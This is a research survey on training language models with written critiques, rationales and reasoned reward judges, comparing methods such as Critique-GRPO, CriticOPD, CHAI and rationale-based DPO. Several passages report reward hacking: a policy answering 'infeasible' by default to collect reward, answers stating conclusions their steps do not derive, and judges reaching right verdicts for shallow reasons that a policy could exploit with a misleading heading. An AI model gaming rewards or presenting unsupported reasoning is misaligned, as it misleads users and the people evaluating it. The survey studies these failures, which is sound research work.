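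Shortest Path is the clearest case of critiques removing a false claim. Under verdict-only training, the policy came to answer "infeasible" for every grid, whether or not a path existed. That answer was correct often enough to earn some reward, and the policy rarely found a real path, which would have earned more. This may also explain why two columns of the table show almost the same score, since both could be close to the share of grids with no path. A critic who pointed out a legal move helped the policy stop answering "infeasible" by default.

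The story-writing result is harder to interpret. Song and colleagues also tested Feedback Descent, a method that uses written feedback to improve the model's instructions without changing the model itself. It scored 8.25 on LitBench, well above verdict-only training, but 5.30 on the broader WritingBench, below the untrained model. Some of the benefit on LitBench may therefore have come from tailoring the instructions to what its judge scores highly.

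To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". The policy still got a second attempt, and the algorithm stayed the same. Full critiques gave better results than these verdicts on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, except that with simple training on Knights and Knaves, first attempts were about equally poor either way, because that method carries almost nothing over to first attempts.

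This is the study's most direct evidence that a written critique helps more than a verdict alone. However, the critic was a much stronger model, and it sometimes gave away the answer. In one Shortest Path example, it listed every square on the route. Removing the critique therefore removed the stronger model's solutions as well as its reasons, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Right answers with missing reasons

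When the reward depends on the final answer, the policy can also learn bad explanations. In a Knights and Knaves example that Song and colleagues present as a success, the critic pointed out that the policy's first attempt was circular and suggested testing assumptions for contradictions. The policy's second attempt gave the puzzle's only consistent solution but did not derive it. Its 14 steps included suggestions to use a truth table and look for contradictions, but the policy did neither before stating who was lying.

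That answer earns full reward, and self-distillation would make the model more likely to give it on the first attempt. A reader who trusted the 14 steps would be persuaded by an argument that the answer does not actually make. One example does not show how common this problem is, and accuracy scores cannot detect it.

Self-distillation may also remove signs of doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a model 100 difficult mathematics problems with varying amounts of help. The model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per answer without help, but only about 9 times when it was given a full correct solution. Confidence is reasonable for a model that can see the solution, but another model that learns from its answers will copy the confidence without having that information.

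Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers it had written itself. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the answers without help, and to 20.2% when it had written them while looking at solutions. Self-distillation did help in chemistry. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the tasks are, because a confident shortcut works on familiar problems but fails on unfamiliar ones.

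The extra information in these experiments was a correct solution, whereas Song and colleagues supplied critiques. Their policy also became more accurate, and it was not a model that reasons at length and questions itself as it does so. But its second attempts likewise used information it would later lack, and it was told not to mention that information. It is unknown whether the policy became more confident when it was wrong.

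### Comparing three kinds of critique

Zhang and colleagues more cleanly separate the effect of a reason from the effect of a correct answer. Their method, Critique-GRPO, asks the model for a second attempt only when every first attempt at a question has failed, so comparing verdicts within the group gives no signal. They tested three kinds of critique: a statement that the solution is incorrect, that statement plus the right answer, and a step-by-step assessment by another model (GPT-4o in the main experiments).

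The first test of these kinds of feedback used a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already finished training on verdicts but still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. When told only that its answer was wrong, the model corrected its answers to 7.1% of those questions. Adding the right answer led to corrections on 6.9%, which is surprising, since the model could have copied it. With a step-by-step critique, the model corrected 55.4%, although only 60% of the critiques counted as valid.

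The differences were much smaller when the models answered without a critic. The scores below are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Feedback during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Verdicts only, best version | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| "Incorrect", with a second attempt | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| "Incorrect" plus the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
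| Step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Telling the model "incorrect" and letting it try again produced a little over 40% of the full critique's advantage over verdicts. The content of the critique added 2.2 to 2.5 points. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the critic's own verdict also set the reward in the full-critique condition, while the short messages relied on an answer key. If anything, this difference probably made the critique look worse.

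The averages also give equal weight to tests of very different sizes. For Qwen2.5-7B, more than four-fifths of the gain over verdicts came from two contests with 70 questions in total, where the model solved 11 more. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, it did slightly worse than the best verdict-only version.

The gains also depended on how the algorithm used the revised answers. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, training on a random critique-guided revision raised the average by 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions added 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving extra weight to parts of the revisions that the policy would have been unlikely to write. This weighting needs successful revisions, so the critiques still contribute to that gain, but a developer who only added critiques to an existing system would have gained little.

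Qwen2.5-7B did worse when trained only by imitation, averaging 34.8 after training to reproduce critiques and 35.2 after training to reproduce corrected answers, compared with 41.2 after ordinary reinforcement learning on verdicts. Song and colleagues' feedback modelling also involves imitating critiques, but combines this with reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues also found some evidence that the benefit does not depend on a stronger critic. When Qwen3-8B criticised its own answers, it scored 68.1, almost the same as with GPT-4o as the critic. For Qwen2.5-7B, a specialised critic with 7 billion parameters gave slightly better results than GPT-4o or a general model with 405 billion.

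### When the critic is not good enough

A critic's skill made a much larger difference in *CriticGEC* (2026), a paper by Chang, Hu and colleagues on Chinese grammar correction. The critic helps a model revise its answer on the spot, but the model does not learn from the critiques. The experiment therefore measures how useful the feedback is but not how much of it a model would retain.

Qwen3-8B first corrected a sentence, then received one round of feedback. Precision is the percentage of its edits that were right, and recall is the percentage of necessary edits that it made. The overall score combines them, with more weight on precision.

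| Critic | Precision | Recall | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.73 | 11.53 | 19.03 |
| Trained critic, full critique | 47.62 | 42.22 | 46.44 |
| Trained critic, verdict only | 20.05 | 14.12 | 18.50 |
| Untuned Qwen3-8B, full critique | 20.37 | 8.42 | 15.87 |

The full critique more than doubled the score. When the same critic could only mark the answer correct or tell the model to try again, the score was slightly lower than with no critic. The model made more of the necessary edits, but a larger share of its edits were wrong, because the feedback indicated that something needed changing without showing what.

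The trained critic had the advantage of learning from more than 250,000 critiques, which Chang and colleagues filtered for usefulness. They kept a critique of a wrong answer only if a model that followed it produced exactly the reference correction. Two people then checked a sample of 200 critiques and found the analysis and advice sound in 95% of them, so a few critiques led to the right correction despite a faulty explanation.

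Part of the improvement probably came from the critic's knowledge of what scores well on the test. The critic had been trained on the same collection of sentences that the test was drawn from, but the correcting model had not. When Chang and colleagues used a correcting model trained on that collection, one round of critique raised its score by only about 2 points, from 52.48 to 54.46. The critic also sometimes called for unnecessary changes. In one sentence, it repeatedly had the model switch between two acceptable phrases, meaning "a foundation for" and "a safeguard for".

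The untuned critic made the results worse, even though Qwen3-8B had successfully criticised its own mathematics in work by Zhang and colleagues. One likely reason is that training can filter out bad advice. If a poor critique leads to a wrong second attempt, that attempt earns no reward and the policy does not learn to repeat it. But at answer time, the model acts on the advice and nothing checks the result. Feedback modelling also lacks this protection, because the policy learns to predict the critic's words whether or not they are true. None of these experiments deliberately varied the errors in critiques, so they give only a rough idea of how much error a policy can tolerate.

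### Accuracy and convincing falsehoods

A more accurate model gives fewer false answers, so these results have some bearing on truthfulness. On Knights and Knaves, self-distillation cut wrong answers from 62.7% under verdict-only training to 19.8%. Judges would also accept fewer wrong answers in total, unless they accepted the remaining ones more than three times as often. The reduction was much smaller in mathematics, where feedback modelling cut wrong answers on MATH500 from 47.4% to 43.3% after training on DAPO. If judges' acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 50% to 55%, they would accept about as many as before. Wen and colleagues saw a much larger rise in their reading task.

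However, that rise came from training on fallible verdicts. Song and colleagues had reliable verdicts for puzzles and mathematics, so their policy received no reward for a persuasive wrong answer. Their results show that critiques can speed up learning when the reward is reliable, but leave open whether critiques can compensate for a judge who is easily fooled.

The benefit may be smaller where there is no answer key. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on open-ended requests from users. A judge model rewarded each answer that it preferred to a reference answer. Adding Critique-GRPO to this reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on five tests from 39.9 to 40.9, but Qwen3-8B's score stayed at 67.0. Their own method showed the model several of its failed attempts with critiques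 of them, and trained it to revise as well as to answer. It raised the scores to 50.2 for Llama and 69.3 for Qwen. But another model, GPT-4o, judged all of these tests by preference, and a convincing falsehood can raise such a score as a better answer can.

To judge factual answers, a critic also needs an outside source. It can find a mistake in a calculation by following the steps, but close reading won't show that a plausible date is wrong. Tayal and colleagues note that when an error comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot identify what is missing. With an outside source, even a verdict can target false statements directly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward in which a checker retrieves documents related to an answer and gives the answer one point only if they support everything in it. The model being trained is not told which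 claim failed.

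## What happens when the reasons in the feedback are wrong, vague or incomplete?

Several groups have trained models on reasons they had deliberately made worse. False reasons did the most harm when the model learned to write them itself. In a captioning experiment, a model trained with false critiques wrote captions no better than those of a model trained without critiques. False reasons did much less harm when they came with a true score and the judge could check them against the task. Vague criticism was sometimes nearly as useful as specific criticism. The groups mostly measured success at video captioning, mathematics and office or customer-service tasks, with one small test of factual accuracy, and none counted how many false answers a judge accepted.

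### Adding rationales to preference data

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) did early work on adding reasons to preference data. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, they had a language model write a rationale for each recorded preference. They took up to 12,000 pairs of answers from each of two public collections, Orca and UltraFeedback. In the main experiments, the model they trained, Mistral-7B-Instruct, also wrote the rationales.

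Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO measures how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred answer:

*m* = β log(π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)) − β log(π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*))

Here *x* is the question, *y*₊ is the preferred answer, *y*₋ is the rejected answer, π is the policy and π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to that copy. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, *m* is β log 4.

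With rationales, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log σ(*m*) − γ log π(*r* | *x*, *y*₊ preferred to *y*₋)

The function σ turns *m* into a number between 0 and 1 that rises with *m*, so −log σ(*m*) shrinks as *m* grows. Ordinary DPO uses only this term. Just and colleagues added a second term, in which *r* is the rationale and γ sets the term's weight. The added term shrinks as the policy becomes more likely to write that rationale after reading the question, both answers and the preference.

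The policy therefore learns to explain preferences as well as to follow them. Users never ask for these explanations, so learning to explain can help only by improving the policy's other answers. The loss includes no check on whether a rationale is true.

Training with rationales took less data. On Orca, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs before GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 60% of the time. With rationales, 3,000 pairs were enough to reach that rate, which eventually passed 66%. GPT-4o also preferred the rationale-trained models to the DPO models in more than 60% of direct comparisons on both collections.

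The effect on factual accuracy was much smaller. Just and colleagues measured hallucination with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. After training on Orca, models trained with rationales answered 35.7% correctly, compared with 34.9% under ordinary DPO. After training on UltraFeedback, the figures were 33.1% and 31.5%. These results do not show whether the remaining wrong answers were more or less convincing.

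Just and colleagues suggest that long answers leave more room for hallucination. Rationales cut the average length of the models' answers by 82% on Orca and 37% on UltraFeedback. But accuracy improved less on Orca, where the cut was larger, so their own figures give this explanation little support.

### When a rationale adds information

Just and colleagues also analyzed how much a rationale can reveal about a preference beyond what the question and the two answers show. Their model treats a rationale as a vote for one of the answers. If the answers alone leave the preference at 50–50, a rationale that always supports the preferred answer supplies one bit of information. A rationale that supports the preferred answer 80% of the time supplies about 0.28 bits, and one that supports it half the time supplies none.

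A rationale adds less information when the preference is already fairly clear. If the answers alone make one preference 90% likely, a perfect rationale adds only 0.47 bits and an 80% reliable one adds 0.10.

According to the analysis, rationales help most when they predict the preference well and the answers alone would make a learner overconfident. This may be the case in UltraFeedback, where preferred answers average 1,305 characters and rejected ones 1,124, so a policy could learn that length is what matters. Ordinary DPO got worse as it trained on more of these pairs, and Just and colleagues think it was exploiting length. A rationale such as "this answer covers every part of the question" would point the policy towards the real reason for the preference.

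This theory only loosely describes the training method. It models a learner that predicts the preference from a rationale, whereas the policy learns to write the rationale from the preference. It also measures only how much information a rationale carries. By that measure, rationales that always support the wrong answer are as valuable as perfect ones, because someone who knew they were always wrong could reverse them. Training a policy to reproduce the rationales does not teach it to make that reversal.

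### Opposite, irrelevant and general rationales

Just and colleagues rewrote each rationale to mean the opposite and trained a model on the reversed rationales. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, this model won 10% of the time against one trained on the original rationales and lost 87%. They also shuffled the rationales so that each one explained a preference about a different question. The model trained on these won less than 1% of comparisons and lost 99%.

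These damaged rationales were probably worse than none. Sound rationales beat ordinary DPO, which uses no rationales, by a moderate margin, but they beat the damaged ones almost every time. However, Just and colleagues did not compare the damaged rationales directly with ordinary DPO.

The shuffled rationales show that an explanation can be well written and correct about something yet harmful as training data, possibly because learning to write text unrelated to the question teaches a policy to ignore its input. The results don't establish that irrelevant reasons are worse than false ones, because Just and colleagues shuffled detailed rationales but reversed general ones.

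General rationales name broad qualities such as clarity or conciseness, while detailed ones refer to particular points in the answers. The model learned faster from the general ones, although with 3,000 pairs, training on either kind produced a model that beat one trained with ordinary DPO in more than 57% of comparisons. Just and colleagues think general rationales carry over more easily from one question to the next.

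That is an advantage when the aim is to write answers a judge prefers. It is less relevant to truthfulness, because a reason like "this answer is clearer" can improve a model's style without correcting a wrong date. Training on such reasons could make false answers clearer and more convincing.

### Damaging one property at a time

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of different faults in feedback. The researchers wanted models to describe videos in detail, including how the camera moves. In their system, CHAI, a model drafts a caption and a trained expert critiques it, noting what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model revises the caption using the critique, and the expert keeps editing the critique until the caption is right. A reviewer then checks the result.

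Cen and colleagues used these critiques to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes video as input. It learned to write captions, to tell a corrected caption from its faulty draft, and to write critiques. They then repeated the training with critiques that Gemini 2.5 Pro had damaged in one of three ways:

- To make a critique inaccurate, Gemini replaced a correct point with a false one. For example, "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is wearing blue, not white". If the draft had no errors, Gemini invented one.
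- To make it incomplete, Gemini removed a necessary correction.
- To make it unconstructive, Gemini kept the objection but removed the fix, leaving "the man is not wearing white".

The caption and critique scores below measure how much of the wording matches an expert reference. The middle column shows how often the model picked the corrected caption, as a percentage. Guessing would give 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Captions | Picking the better caption | Critiques |
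|---|---|---|---|
| Experts', after review | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |
| Experts', before review | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Unconstructive | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Gemini's own, written with the video | 12.7 | 62.0 | 26.2 |
| Gemini's own, written without the video | 10.9 | 44.5 | 21.1 |
| None (captions only) | 12.0 | 50.9 | 5.5 |

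Inaccuracy lowered scores the most on all three measures. It lowered caption scores by 6.1 points, compared with 5.7 for incompleteness and 4.8 for missing fixes. The differences were much larger when the model had to pick the better caption: inaccuracy lowered scores by 42.7 points, incompleteness by 33.2 and missing fixes by 22.6.

A model trained on captions alone (last row) scored 12.0 for its own captions, 6.2 points below the full system and almost the same as the model with inaccurate critiques. A single kind of error in the critiques was therefore enough to cancel nearly all of the full system's gain. The critiques may not account for that whole gain, though, because the captions-only model also had no practice at telling good captions from bad ones.

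The middle column is the most relevant to truthfulness, since a model that can't recognise the more accurate caption would make a poor judge. With inaccurate critiques, the model did slightly worse than guessing. This effect is surprisingly large if the errors affected only the critiques. But in CHAI's normal workflow, a model uses each critique to write the final caption. If that also happened with the inaccurate critiques, the model would have been learning to prefer captions that contained false points.

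The critiques Gemini wrote without the video come closest to feedback that is plausible but uninformed, because Gemini saw only the draft caption and had to guess what might be wrong with it. Training on these critiques gave the lowest scores for captions and for picking the better caption. Letting Gemini watch the video helped, but its critiques still produced worse results than the experts' unreviewed critiques.

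Even the experts made mistakes that affected accuracy. Cen and colleagues accepted only the top 3% of more than 600 applicants and trained them for a month, yet the second review raised accuracy at picking the better caption from 73.1% to 89.8%.

The exact ranking of the three faults is less certain than the overall harm, because one false point may not be as severe as one missing correction. The critique scores also favor the complete critiques partly because the expert references include fixes, so a model that has learned to leave fixes out will match their wording less well. A caption can lose points for an omission or an unusual phrase as well as for a false statement.

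### Misleading comments with a true score

In the experiments described so far, the policy learned to write the reasons itself. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, instead tested misleading feedback that could affect the policy only through a reward. They trained Gemma4-E4B, a small model, as an assistant that reads files, runs code and produces documents. After each task, a larger model playing the user gave one score and one written comment.

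Their training method then works as follows:

1. The assistant attempts the same task seven more times in separate copies of the files.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the task, the assistant's first attempt, the score and the comment, and writes a marking scheme.
3. Another frozen copy marks the seven new attempts using that scheme, without seeing the user's feedback.
4. Training uses these marks as the rewards.

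Tan and colleagues trained the model on 320 research tasks, such as checking a paper's claims against its code. They had the simulated user write deliberately misleading comments on 20%, 50% or 80% of the tasks. These comments were confident and specific, and asked for changes that contradicted the task or the evidence, but the scores stayed accurate. After training, the researchers tested the model on new tasks of the same kind.

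| Feedback during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 21.30 |
| No user feedback | 28.23 |
| Accurate score, no comment | 29.10 |
| Accurate score, 80% of comments misleading | 28.95 |

At all three rates, the model did better than it had before training and better than a model trained without user feedback. But at 80%, the comments no longer helped, since the score alone gave a slightly better result. A model with accurate comments scored 32.56 after 300 tasks, so misleading comments at that rate removed roughly a third of the total improvement and about all of the improvement that came from comments.

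The damage was limited because wrong feedback left the marking schemes about as accurate as they were without feedback. In a separate check of 100 tasks, Tan and colleagues compared the schemes' rankings of the seven attempts with the true rankings. The average correlation was 0.82 with accurate feedback, 0.68 without feedback and 0.67 with wrong feedback.

The model that wrote the marking scheme could read the task and its files, which helped it reject some false instructions. In one case, the user told the assistant to replace a figure of 7.8% with an invented 12.5% and to write a report instead of the required spreadsheet. The marking scheme still called for the spreadsheet and the original figure. This did not always work. In another task, the user said rank 1 meant the lowest average when it meant the highest, and one of the marking criteria repeated the mistake.

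These results are encouraging about careless or hostile comments, but the experiment pairs the right score with the wrong reason, which is an unusual combination for a user to give. Someone who believes a convincing falsehood would probably give it a high score as well as a mistaken explanation, and the experiment does not test that case.

### Specific and generic criticism

A critique can also be true but too vague to identify the error. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this in mathematics. It starts from a common method in which a small student model writes a solution and a stronger teacher model scores each word by how likely the teacher would have been to write it.

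A weakness of this method is that the student's mistakes can mislead the teacher. On problems it could usually solve, the teacher reached the right answer 82% of the time when it started afresh, but only 29% of the time when it had to continue from near the end of a student's wrong solution. In the second case, 35% of its attempts ended with the student's wrong answer. Yet the teacher could often recognise such mistakes when the researchers asked it to list them. Of the errors it named, 73–81% were real, according to another model that had the answer key.

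The proposed method, CriticOPD, uses this. The teacher receives the right answer and writes a critique that lists the errors in the student's solution and suggests a fix for each. The student keeps its solution up to the last error and rewrites the rest using the critique. The teacher also uses the critique to score the new ending, and the student learns to produce that ending without the critique.

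The researchers varied the content of the feedback. The generic version was "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." The scores are averages over six mathematics tests for a student model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Feedback for the rewrite | Average score |
|---|---|
| Specific critique and right answer | 54.57 |
| Specific critique only | 53.72 |
| Generic message | 53.11 |
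| Right answer only | 48.67 |
| No rewrite (ordinary method) | 50.08 |

The generic message kept about two-thirds of the improvement over the ordinary method. A specific critique that didn't include the right answer was only 0.6 points better than the generic message, barely more than the variation between training runs.

However, the generic message still came with accurate information about where the solution went wrong, because the teacher found the errors and the student restarted just after the last one. The comparison shows that describing the error added little once the student was restarting from the right place, but it doesn't show how well a generic message would work by itself.

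Giving the student the right answer without a critique was worse than having no rewrite. The researchers think the student jumped to the given answer without correcting its derivation, and so learned to state answers instead of working them out. If so, correct but incomplete feedback can teach a model to make claims that its reasoning does not support. Zhang and colleagues found no such harm from giving the right answer. In their method, the model started over, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

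The two projects also report conflicting results for Critique-GRPO, Zhang and colleagues' method. In the CriticOPD experiments, it lowered the same student's average from 34.07 to 31.85, although it used the same critic and the feedback included the right answer. A good critique is evidently not enough if the training method uses it poorly, and results from one method may not carry over to another.

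### What the critic knows

If poor critiques are harmful, a developer could try to improve them by giving the critic better instructions or more information. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches in *Beyond Corrected Actions*. They trained models to handle airline and retail customer service and, in a separate test, to shop on a simulated website.

A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every action the trained model took. When Gemma judged an action wrong, it wrote a critique and a corrected action. The trained model then learned to write both, with its own mistake still visible. After training, the trained model worked without a critic and did not have to criticise itself.

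The critic's detailed instructions described the kinds of mistake to look for, such as changing the wrong order or skipping a required identity check. The task information included the correct actions, the user's hidden situation and the criteria for success. The table shows the percentage of customer-service tasks that three models completed after training on critiques from each condition.

| What the critic had | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
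|---|---|---|---|
| Task information and detailed instructions | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 |
| Task information only | 40.1 | 50.0 | 60.7 |
| Detailed instructions only | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 |
| Neither | 32.9 | 43.3 | 57.2 |
| No training | 24.5 | 42.4 | 47.8 |

Taking away the task information lowered scores by 7.5 points on average when the critic had detailed instructions. Taking away the detailed instructions lowered scores by only 2.7 points when the critic had the task information, and by about one point when it didn't.

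A critic with the right information can help a model even if it is no more capable than that model. When Gemma 4 31B learned from critiques of its own actions, its success rate rose from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in shopping. This agrees with Cen and colleagues' finding that Gemini wrote more useful critiques when it had access to the video.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the reason and the fix separately. Across four models and both kinds of task, the average success rate was 42.8% before training. It rose to 52.5% when the models learned only the corrected actions, 57.4% when they learned only the critiques, and 59.5% when they learned both. The critiques alone helped more than the corrections alone, whereas Cen and colleagues found that removing the fix from a critique hurt results considerably. These findings may be compatible, because a critique such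 as "you cancelled the order before confirming the customer's identity" makes the right action fairly obvious without stating it.

### Feedback that changes only the context

All the training results above come from changing a model's parameters. A developer can instead put feedback, or lessons drawn from it, in the text the model reads while working. The quality of the feedback then matters only if the model reads it and can act on it.

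Tan and colleagues tested two methods of this kind. EvoSkill turns past feedback into written instructions, and CASCADE finds successful past tasks to use as examples. On the test of research tasks, EvoSkill raised the untrained model's score from 21.30 to 26.90, and CASCADE raised it to 24.93. Training on the full sequence of tasks raised it to 41.22.

Small models may not read their instructions. When Tan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a set of instructions that it could choose to open, it opened them less than 1% of the time. Its score did not change when a stronger model wrote clearer instructions. The stronger model, GLM-5.2, opened its instructions 80% of the time and scored 87.5, compared with 81.1 without them.

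Feedback that a model reads can interrupt work that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied a critic that watches an agent (a model carrying out a task in several steps) and predicts whether it will fail. Given one failing and one successful run, the critic would rate the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either added a warning to the agent's context or undid the last action and let the agent try again.

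The effect depended heavily on the agent. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the best version of the intervention lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5%. It lowered Qwen-3-8B's by 2.3 points and left GLM-4.7's unchanged. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks where the agents usually failed, it raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate by 2.8 points.

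Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If *p* is the share of tasks the agent would fail without help, *r* is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins, then

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

In a trial on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of tasks without the intervention. The intervention turned about 12% of those failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed only 40% of tasks and the other two rates had stayed the same, it would have lost about 29 percentage points.

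The critic in these experiments gave a yes-or-no prediction, and neither form of intervention explained what the agent had done wrong. The results show that feedback from an accurate critic can disrupt an agent that would otherwise have succeeded, but they don't show whether more detailed feedback would do the same. A specific reason might help the agent recognise a false alarm, or it might make the false alarm more persuasive. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the rates of rescue and disruption on about 50 tasks before using a critic, because its accuracy alone does not predict whether it will help.

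## Does training a judge to give the right reasons make its verdicts more reliable?

In several experiments, judges rewarded for good reasons as well as right verdicts became more accurate, including on questions with objectively correct answers. The effect on the models these judges train is less clear. Those models scored higher on preference tests, but in the one project that also tested them on mathematics, science and programming, they were slightly less accurate than before training.

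### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model reads a request and two answers, writes its reasons, and names the better answer. Developers often train it on verdicts alone, rewarding it when its choice matches a person's. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model that guesses will be right half the time, and each lucky guess reinforces whatever reasons the model wrote before it.

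Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example in which a user asked for advertisements for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". Answer A offered four advertisements with hashtags, and answer B offered three shorter ones. Human experts preferred B. They gave four reasons, one of which counted against B:

- A never names the product, Tips.
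- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- A's advertisements are longer than 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose B. o3-mini's reasons included B's emoji, its clear layout and its heading, "Under 100 Characters". It gave none of the experts' reasons, and it relied on the heading for the length instead of counting the characters. The stronger model, o3, gave three of the experts' four reasons, omitting only the hashtags. Training on verdicts alone would reward both judges equally, though a policy could probably get o3-mini to choose advertisements of any length by putting the same heading above them.

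Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model behaves well in training to hide other aims. Nothing in the example suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges give flawed reasons for correct verdicts by comparing their reasons with human-written critiques. The reasons were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, the same models rarely reached a right answer through bad reasoning, because a number is much harder to guess than which of two answers is better.

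In one of this team's examples, a judge compares two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct, and prefers the first for its structure. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical inaccuracies. A policy trained by this judge would learn to write well-organised history, whether or not it was accurate.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with experts' reasons

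To measure whether a judge's reasons match those of experts, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written explanations. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the experts' explanation into single, specific points and drops vague remarks such as "B is better overall".
2. The judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model compares the two lists and scores, from 0 to 1, how fully the judge's reasons express each expert point. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one expert point, so a single sweeping criticism can't match several.
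4. The total score, divided by the number of expert points, gives the result for that comparison.

A judge's rationale consistency is its average score over all comparisons. In the advertisement example, o3-mini scores 0% and o3 scores 75%. The full test has 1,000 comparisons covering general conversation, programming, science and several languages. Each comparison has 4.4 expert points on average.

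Wang and colleagues tested 19 recent models. Those with more accurate verdicts generally had higher consistency, but there were large exceptions. Although o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models reached only about 40% consistency. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts would give the same reasons, since people can notice different faults in the same answer.

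The scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching. The judges also ranked in a similar order on 207 creative-writing comparisons for which different annotators gave the reasons (rank correlation 0.85).

### Rewarding the reasons and the verdict together

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with this reward:

reward = rationale score × outcome score

The outcome score is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The rationale score is a version of the consistency measure that gives more credit when matching reasons appear near the top of the list. At each rank where a reason matches an expert point, the method calculates the share of reasons up to that rank that match, then adds up these shares and divides the total by the number of expert points.

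Suppose the experts gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. At rank 1, one reason out of one matches, and at rank 3, two out of three match. The rationale score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. The reward is 0.42 if the judge's verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the matches had come fourth and fifth, the rationale score would have been (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16.

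The judge also gets no reward for a right verdict without matching reasons, so a lucky guess scores no better than a mistake. The outcome score is necessary too, because when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began giving verdicts that conflicted with its own reasons.

They compared judges trained on the combined reward with judges trained the same way on verdicts alone. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on two tests.

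| Judge | RM-Bench, verdicts only | RM-Bench, combined | JudgeBench, verdicts only | JudgeBench, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

RM-Bench tests whether a judge can notice subtle differences in content without being distracted by style. The JudgeBench result is more relevant to truthfulness because its labels reflect objective correctness instead of people's preferences (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, *JudgeBench*, 2024). On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the combined reward raised accuracy from 55.8% to 66.9% for the smaller judge and from 65.6% to 73.4% for the larger one. The 82.0% score was a record at the time, but *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists scores of about 88% to 94% for several newer general-purpose models, possibly on a different selection of questions.

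During training, judges that learned the experts' reasons earned almost the same reward for their verdicts as judges that did not. Learning the reasons did help on new kinds of question, where a shortcut such as preferring the longer answer may stop working.

Training also changed the reasons. Consistency fell from 25% to 21% under verdict-only training and rose to 37% under the combined reward. Verdict-only training raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%, while the combined reward almost eliminated such reasons. However, the 37% was measured on preferences from the same collection that supplied the training data. On the creative-writing comparisons, consistency went from 24% to 17% under verdict-only training and to 25% under the combined reward, so the combined reward mostly prevented a decline there.

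Wang, Wang and colleagues got similar results by giving judges extra reward when their critiques resembled human ones. They also had judges pick the best of eight answers from a small model. On MATH500, picking at random would give 62.9% accuracy, while a judge trained on verdicts alone reached 66.0% and one trained with critiques reached 67.6%. On a programming test, the verdict-only judge did worse than random selection (75.0% versus 77.1%), while the judge trained with critiques reached 86.0%.

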